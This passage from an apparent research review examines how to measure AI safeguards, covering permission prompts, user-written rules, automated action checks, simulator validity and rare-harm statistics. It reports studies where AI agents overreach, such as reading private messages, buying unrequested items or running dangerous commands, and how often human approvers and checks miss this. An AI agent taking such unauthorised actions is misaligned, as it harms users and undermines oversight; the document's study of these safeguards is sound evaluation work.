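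*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found no such gain in routine use. The 271 radiologists in the study caught 85.3% of cancers in about 496,000 mammograms read with detection software and 87.3% in about 130,000 read without it. The false alarm rates were 8.4% with the software and 8.6% without it. Radiologists who worked both ways caught a smaller share of cancers when they used the software.

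The early study required a careful unaided reading first, so the software could only add to it. A second look may also find a few cancers without any marks. In a busy clinic, radiologists may hurry the first reading because they expect the software to help, or ignore the marks because most are false. The routine data can't show which of these happened, and nobody assigned the software at random, but a 20% gain would have been hard to miss in a study of that size.

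### Trained drivers who prevent the crash

A skilled operator can also hide a system's failures. In Schwall and colleagues' study of Waymo's cars, 62% of the contacts occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if a trained operator had not taken over. Counting only the actual contacts would have understated the number the software would have had on its own by a factor of 2.6.

Experienced engineers can have the same effect on tests of agents. If an engineer notices an agent heading toward the wrong folder and interrupts it, the record shows no harmful action, but a less experienced user might have let it continue. Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach avoid part of this problem because they include actions that employees refused, but they can't include actions that employees prevented by interrupting earlier or wording the request more carefully. A tester could recover some of these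 by restarting the agent in a sandbox from the moment it was interrupted and recording what it does next.

### Good advice that users don't get

Ordinary users may also get less out of a system than its designers do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever sources that person would normally use at home.

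When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The comparison group, who mostly used search engines and familiar health websites, did significantly better than the people who used the models. The gap between the models and their users was smaller for the choice of care. The models got this right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the comparison group.

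Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, traced where the correct answers went:

| Condition | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, full scenario written by doctors | 95% |
| Model alone, described in a user's own words | 83% |
| Model in a real conversation with a user | 64% |
| User's final answer after the conversation | 34% |

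Raman and colleagues point out that the size of each step depends on the order of the changes. Still, about half of the loss came after the models had finished responding. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and users were not good at choosing among them.

The scoring probably widens the gap somewhat, since an answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and users listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The study also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. That would help when users leave out necessary information, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely. But more medical knowledge alone could not close the gap, because the models could already give 95% of the answers.

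How well permission prompts work also depends on whether they give the user the relevant information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests when a conventional prompt briefly described the action, and 43% when the prompt gave the action's exact details. When the prompt also repeated the user's original instructions and explained how earlier steps had led to the request, they approved 24%. Approval of safe requests fell only from 92% to 86%.

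### Rules that people write for themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether standing rules protect people who can't judge each action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

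One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

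| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions referred | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Self-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from automated review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the difference from approval of every action was similar in the original sample, at 25 points.

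Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, which left each decision to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under a rule that always allowed them. No task required private data, so a rule against reading it would have blocked two kinds of overreach without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule.

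It is less clear why people with their own rules approved more of the overreach they were asked about (67%, against 40% in the group that decided on every action). Selection may explain some of the difference, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But it can't explain all of it, because the spending rule screened out very few people. Of the 35 participants, 31 chose "ask first" for spending, and 61% of those 31 approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the people who decided on every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful.

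Even the rules group, which blocked 39.6% of overreach, did about three times as well as Anthropic's professional testers. Amateurs are unlikely to be better at spotting dangerous commands. Yan's prompts used plain language, such as "Read your private messages", whereas the testers had to understand a shell command. The difference in harm should have favored the testers, because their planted command was clearly dangerous while much of Yan's overreach was mild. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Without that item, the group blocked 68% of overreach instead of 59.6%.

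### When hazards are common

Yan's participants also encountered overreach in 7 of 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. Other tests with frequent hazards produced results much closer to Yan's. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure.

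| Study | Participants | Harmful share of prompts | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | 66% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | One prompt per session | 14% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of frequency. In the closest match, players missed 11.7% of the threats in Wauters' most obvious category, which includes commands to erase a whole computer, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. But unlike the testers, the players also knew that the point was to catch threats.

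Experiments on visual search provide better evidence, because they change how often targets appear while keeping the task the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Searchers who rarely find anything miss more targets because they give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Both habits are often sensible, since "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer.

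The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

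A rough calculation suggests that the frequency of overreach could account for much of the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. In the luggage experiment, the odds of a miss were 5.7 times as high when 1% of images contained a tool as when 50% did. If the odds of a miss rose by the same factor for Yan's participants, they would stop about 21% of overreach instead of 59.6%. Judging a described action is a different task from finding an object in a cluttered image, so the calculation shows only that the effect could be large enough.

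Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands, so frequency within the session can't be the whole explanation. They may have learned from earlier work with agents that prompts are nearly always harmless, or they may not have understood the commands.

Tests with frequent hazards also favor people over automated checks. People pay less attention when harm is rare, but rarity doesn't make a check that judges each action separately more likely to miss a harmful one. If a third of the actions in a company's test were harmful, its users could look nearly as good as such a check and then do much worse than it in ordinary work.

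### Nothing to lose

Like Anthropic's testers, Yan's participants had no data of their own to lose. Owners may be more careful, and they know which files matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely practitioners examine an agent's actions depends partly on the consequences. On this view, the 13.6% catch rate is too low for people who are protecting their own work.

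Real work also gives people reasons to be less careful. Salerno and colleagues found that scrutiny depends partly on time pressure and trust in the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the result doesn't suggest that awareness of danger is enough to make people careful.

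Yan's participants also lost nothing in the simulation by turning down travel insurance that they might have wanted on a real trip. Their only job was to approve or refuse the assistant's actions, so they may have been more suspicious than they would be with their own assistant. Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to complete, so refusing a command could slow them down, while approving a dangerous one did them no harm. This may have made them less careful than owners would be.

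The evidence on frequency is stronger than the evidence on stakes. The hospital radiologists missed more cancers when reading scans for real patients than in the later session, where nobody's health depended on their answers. Yan's 59.6% is therefore probably too high for ordinary use, where overreach is much rarer. Whether people protecting their own files would do much better than 13.6% remains unknown. Researchers could test this by giving participants a bonus that shrinks whenever they approve a harmful action or refuse a useful one, and by randomly varying the size of the bonus and the frequency of harmful actions.

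## How can one measure whether simulator scores predict real results?

Researchers check a simulator by running the same systems in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. The results may match in how often each system succeeds, in which systems do better than others, or in which situations the systems fail and why.

A company choosing between two versions of an automated action check only needs a simulator to rank them correctly. To estimate how much harm the check prevents, it needs an accurate catch rate, and to improve the check, it needs the simulator to reproduce the failures that occur in real use. Recent robot simulators often rank systems correctly but overestimate or underestimate their performance. Simulated users of AI agents have a weaker record of predicting real results, and studies of them have measured whether the agent completes its task, not whether a safeguard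 stops harm.

### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation policies in a laboratory room and in a 3D scan of the same room. Each policy had to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point and stop within 20 centimeters of it. Each made three attempts at each of five routes in each of three obstacle arrangements. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

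The researchers measured agreement with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across policies:

*correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]*

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are policy i's scores in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. A value near 0 means that there is almost no linear relationship between the two.

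The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with settings close to those of a 2019 public competition. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and policies had learned in training to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped whenever its bump sensors touched something. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through the wall, so some routes were scored as shorter than the shortest possible one.

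Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated and real results agreed most closely with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short routes. On that score, the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The nine policies averaged 0.57 in reality, and their simulated average fell from 0.67 to 0.52, so the simulator went from overstating their performance by 0.10 to understating it by 0.05.

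These improved figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room that they used to report it. The finding about sliding is likely to hold elsewhere because it has a clear physical explanation. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted it. The finding about random error is more surprising, since real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error did not match their robot.

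A sandbox for agents can have a similar flaw. If it accepts a delete command that a real server would refuse, a test may count harm that could not have happened, and an agent trained in the sandbox may learn shortcuts that don't work outside it.

### What a ranking mistake costs

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that correlation has two weaknesses as a measure of how well a simulator ranks policies. It can be low even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly, if the relationship between simulated and real scores isn't a straight line. And when several policies are about equally good in reality, a little noise can change it a lot. Counting ranking mistakes doesn't help much either, because the count gives the same weight to a harmless mix-up of two nearly equal policies as to a mix-up of a good policy and a bad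 one.

Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation, weighs each mistake by its size. For each policy, one finds all the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real scores among them. The measure is the average of these differences over all N policies:

*MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ*

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of policies i and j, and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better, and a perfect ranking gives zero.

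With invented success rates for four policies and two simulators, the measures come out like this:

| Policy | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| D | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Correlation with real scores | | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 0.20 |

For Simulator 2, the correlation is 0.03 / √(0.065 × 0.10), or 0.37. The simulator ranks A below C, although A is really 30 points better, and this is the largest ranking error for both A and C. The largest error for B is 20 points, because the simulator also ranks B below C. It ranks D correctly. The average of the largest errors for A, B, C and D is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0) / 4, or 0.20.

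Simulator 2 gets the average exactly right, but a developer who relied on it would choose policy C and get a 40% success rate instead of 70%. Simulator 1 would lead to the right choice, although it overstates every policy's success rate by 15 to 25 points. Neither measure detects that overstatement, because adding 20 points to every score changes neither the correlation nor the ranking. Anyone who needs to know the actual success rates must also report the gap between simulated and real scores.

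Li and colleagues tested six policies on a Google robot and in simulation. When they made the simulated scenes look as much like the real ones as they could, the correlation averaged 0.92 and the rank violation 0.056. When they averaged each policy's results over heavily randomized scenes, agreement was worse, at 0.78 and 0.143, although such randomization can help in training. Testers who randomize conditions for an agent safeguard should therefore include one set that resembles ordinary use as closely as possible, and report its results separately.

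The same study has some of the better evidence on failures. Tables with an unfamiliar pattern lowered success by 25% on average in reality and 24% in simulation, while unfamiliar plain colors lowered it by only 4% and 2%. In simulation, one policy, Octo-Base, also appeared much more sensitive than another to the look of the robot's own arm. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference. A prediction made before the real test is more convincing than agreement found afterward, because nobody could have tuned the simulator to match the result.

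### Learned video simulators

Many recent robot simulators are video models. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy then responds to those images. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) stresses that a reliable simulator must follow the robot's actions faithfully and agree with real outcomes, as well as produce convincing images.

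*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons of simulator scores with real robot results. It tested eight policies for a two-armed robot in Google DeepMind's video model and in more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but, like some other tests, understated their real success rates.

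Other video simulators have instead overestimated real scores. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores were strongly correlated across four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy, although that comparison had only five real runs for each policy and task. The direction of the error evidently depends on the simulator, so testers can't apply a standard discount to simulated scores.

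*RoboWorld* (2026) checked simulated results against the leaderboard of RoboArena, where a network of evaluators compares policies on real robots. Across eight policies, the correlation was 0.989. Agreement improved with more varied environments and tasks.

Simulator scores can have a high correlation with the results they are meant to predict and still be wrong about the strongest policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested video models against a conventional simulator instead of real robots. One model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. Developers usually choose among their strongest candidates, so accuracy about the weak ones is of little use to them. This is a good reason to report more than one measure, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does with correlation and rank violation.

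Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator to look for dangerous behavior. They edited hazards into the starting images and ran a policy from there. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

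This shows that a simulator can find real dangers without putting anyone at risk. It doesn't show how many dangers the simulator misses, because the researchers started from failures the simulator had already found. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, so a failure in simulation may not be a real danger.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

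Even a simulator that gets the level wrong can help to estimate it. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. The tester runs a large number of cases in simulation and a small random sample of cases both in simulation and in reality. The paired cases show how far off the simulator is, and the tester corrects the simulated average by that amount:

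*estimate = mean of N simulated results + mean of (real − simulated) over n pairs*

Suppose 78% of 2,000 simulated runs succeed. Another 100 cases are run both in simulation, where 77% succeed, and in reality, where 64% do. Subtracting that 13-point gap from 78% gives an estimated real success rate of 65%.

If the pairs are separate from the other simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

*variance = Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N*

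Simulated runs are cheap, so N can be large and the last term nearly disappears. The precision then depends on how consistently the simulated and real results differ from case to case. The 77% and 64% in the example could come from very different sets of 100 pairs:

| Both succeed | Only simulation succeeds | Only reality succeeds | Both fail | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
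| 64 | 13 | 0 | 23 | 3.5 points |
| 60 | 17 | 4 | 19 | 4.5 points |
| 49 | 28 | 15 | 8 | 6.5 points |

The estimate is 65% in every row. The 100 real runs alone would give 64% with a standard error of 4.8 points. In the top row, the simulator is as useful as about 90 extra real runs. In the bottom row, simulated and real results are unrelated, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

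Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects, using 60 pairs at a time. The method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by more than 25% when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and by more than 20% when it was 0.59. In a set of easier starting positions, the correlation was about zero and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

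These correlations are across cases for one policy, whereas those of Kadian and colleagues are across policies. A simulator can rank policies well but predict poorly whether a particular attempt will succeed. Badithela and colleagues call such predictions extremely challenging, partly because a real robot may succeed once and then fail from the same starting position. To reduce the noise, they averaged several simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real attempt.

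The correction also requires the pairs to be a random sample from the same population of cases as the other simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues met this condition only approximately, because they took the additional simulated objects from an online collection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same method for more delicate robot tasks.

### Simulated customers

Tests of AI agents often need a user who explains the task and answers questions, and developers commonly use a language model to play this role. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

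*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than AgentRobustBench, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models specially trained to imitate people or users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role.

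The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. They tended to give all the necessary details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29%.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

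*calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|*

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and p_sim(b) and p_human(b) are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated users and with people. If a simulator overstated success by 20 percentage points on half the tasks and understated it by 20 on the rest, its average success rate would be correct but its calibration error would be 0.20.

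The calibration error was 0.081 between groups of people and ranged from 0.081 to 0.339 for simulators. The best simulator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched people's success rates as well as other people did, but it behaved much less like a person overall. On an index of resemblance to people that also covers how users write, share information and rate the agent, it scored 60 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 93.

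Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a similar split in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*. They built a simulated double of each of 40 people who had used Amazon's shopping assistant. The doubles usually matched their human counterparts on whether to buy something, but only about 2% chose the same product.

### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, from zero to five. This selection fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the overall gap was only about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points.

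With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulated user was 60%.

Chance probably explains some of the difference on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent's simulated success rate over all the shop tasks was about 68%, so another set of simulated runs would more likely have raised that group's success rate than lowered it.

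Agreement also depended on who the users were. White speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6% and a calibration error of 11.7 points, compared with 39.4% and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, agreement was also worse for participants in India, Nigeria and Kenya than for speakers of Standard American English. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, so those results could not have matched two groups whose success rates differed by 11 points.

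Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the real ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too much effort into fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little into helping it deal with misunderstandings.

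### From task success to miss rates

None of these studies of simulated users measured a safeguard's miss rate, so they don't show whether a miss rate found with simulated users would hold with real ones. Good agreement on task success would not show this either, because harmful actions are too rare to affect the success rate much. Suppose that 1,000 sessions contain 10 harmful actions, and that a check misses one of them with simulated users but five with real users. The miss rate would be 10% with simulated users and 50% with real ones, but the success rate would differ by only 0.4 percentage points, even if every miss turned a successful session into a failed one.

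A session can also count as a success even if the agent did something harmful. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the task successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had marked as failures. Some of these may have been reasonable alternative solutions, but a user who gets the refund they wanted may not notice that the agent also changed another order.

Differences between simulated users and people could affect a safeguard directly. An automated check has to decide what the user authorized, and a simulated user who explains everything at the start gives it more information. It is uncertain whether this lowers the miss rate, since explicit requests did not clearly help Claude Code's check in the test by Ji and colleagues. The problem is more serious for permission prompts, because the safeguard is the user's attention. Simulated users would have to reproduce the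 decline in catch rate that Anthropic's testers showed over a session, and their results on customer service tasks don't suggest that they would.

A direct comparison would test the safeguard with simulated users and with people, and compare the share of harmful actions it misses in each case, counting only those that reach it. Researchers could run the sessions in a sandbox. If they tested several safeguards, they could also calculate the rank violation and check whether the tests with simulated users at least identify the best one.

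Prediction-powered inference could then help correct the simulated miss rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check misses 6% of 2,000 simulated harmful actions. The tester also has 50 harmful actions from real sessions and rebuilds each of them in the simulator. The check misses 9 of the real actions (18%) and 3 of the rebuilt ones (6%). Adding the difference between these two rates to the original simulated rate gives a corrected miss rate of 6 + (18 − 6), or 18%. If the 3 rebuilt actions it misses are copies of real actions it also misses, the standard error is about 4.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the real actions alone.

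The simulator adds little precision here. The correction is valid only if the 50 actions are a random sample of the harmful actions in real sessions and the 2,000 simulated ones represent the same mix. An incident log is not a random sample because it leaves out unnoticed harm. To get one, a company would have to pick sessions at random and have people search them for harm.

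## How many clean runs does it take to show that a rare harm is rare?

To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in at most one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without it. The runs must be independent and resemble ordinary use, and someone must check them closely enough to notice the harm. Driverless cars are only now approaching the mileage needed to draw conclusions about death rates from such a calculation. Published tests of agent safeguards are far too small to rule out rare disasters.

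### The rule of three

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of causing harm, whatever happens in the others. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A check that stops 50 harmful actions out of 50 could still have a miss rate of about 6%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound depends on how plausible different rates were before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

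Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance is to use it for side effects that nobody saw in trials but that patients reported later. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. After a trial with 600 patients, the upper bound is 1 in 200, even if the side effect occurs in only 1 in a million patients.

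*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If reviewers notice a harm with probability d, a run looks clean with probability 1 − dp, and the bound becomes 3/(dn), so it doubles if reviewers notice only half of the harms.

For a safeguard's miss rate, n is the number of harmful actions that reached the safeguard. If 10,000 sessions contained only 10 such actions and the safeguard stopped them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, using the exact formula, which matters when n is this small. Records therefore need to separate misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

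### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to automated cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Other goals take much longer:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
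|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet is safer, if it is really 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, the chance of showing fewer deaths would be 50%. If the fleet were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

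These figures assume a constant rate of harm and an exactly known human benchmark. Neither assumption is quite true, and Kalra and Paddock call their own results optimistic. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark can change during testing.

Waymo's total has passed 275 million miles. In October, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put it above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Those miles include at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo car as it turned into a parking lot, landed in front of another vehicle and later died in the hospital.

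Each death raises the mileage needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a 20% one. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about an 87% chance of having no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which is few enough to demonstrate that its rate is below the human one. Waymo was adding almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, so it could reach that total within two years. But the national death rate is only a rough benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways, motorcycles and rural roads.

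Other companies' miles add little evidence. Baidu's Apollo Go had logged more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but outsiders can't tell how many of them were clean because, according to Understanding AI, the Chinese government does not publish crash data. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December without saying how many were supervised (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

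The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Waymo pools miles from all its software versions because splitting them by version would leave too few miles for each. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT objects that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

Clean miles on city streets also can't bound the risk on new kinds of road, such as freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, partly because three of them had driven into a closed construction zone. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The company says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of crashes.

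Evidence from before road testing might reduce the mileage needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with an assessor who has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than some very low target ε. They make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

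*θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]*

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure at the start that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Then 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 273 million. The reduction in required miles comes almost entirely from the initial confidence, so it is only as well justified as that confidence. Thorough verification of a simple backup system by engineers is a fairly good reason for confidence, but there is much less reason for it with a new agent safeguard that has no comparable predecessors.

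### Why simulated miles don't add up

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and about 20 million on real roads. If the simulated miles had involved no deaths and each counted as an independent run, they would put the death rate at no more than 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 1/36 of the human rate. That would be a very strong conclusion about software that had driven so little on real roads.

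The simulated miles aren't independent, because many repeat the same scenario and all rely on the same model of sensors, roads and people. If simulated pedestrians are too predictable, the error affects every mile with a pedestrian in it.

The worst case is a simulator that leaves out the situation that kills someone. If there is a 5% chance that it does, even a trillion clean simulated miles could not reduce that chance, because the simulated record would be just as clean with this flaw.

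Simulation can concentrate on dangerous situations instead of imitating ordinary driving, most of which is uneventful. It can therefore find faults that road tests would take decades to reveal, but the number found is a poor measure of safety. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 1,000 of these would prevent only as many failures as fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years.

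### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns results from deliberately dangerous tests into an estimate for ordinary use. The tester runs dangerous situations more often than they really occur and gives each run a weight to correct for this:

*weight = real frequency of the situation / its frequency in the test*

*estimated harm rate = sum of the weights of the harmful runs / total number of runs*

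Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits the child in 2% of those cases. The true rate is then 2 collisions per million trips. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary trips would include about one such case and probably no collision.

If the tester instead puts the child into half of the 10,000 trips, there will be about 100 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again 2 per million. Ordinary simulation would take about 50 million trips to produce 100 collisions.

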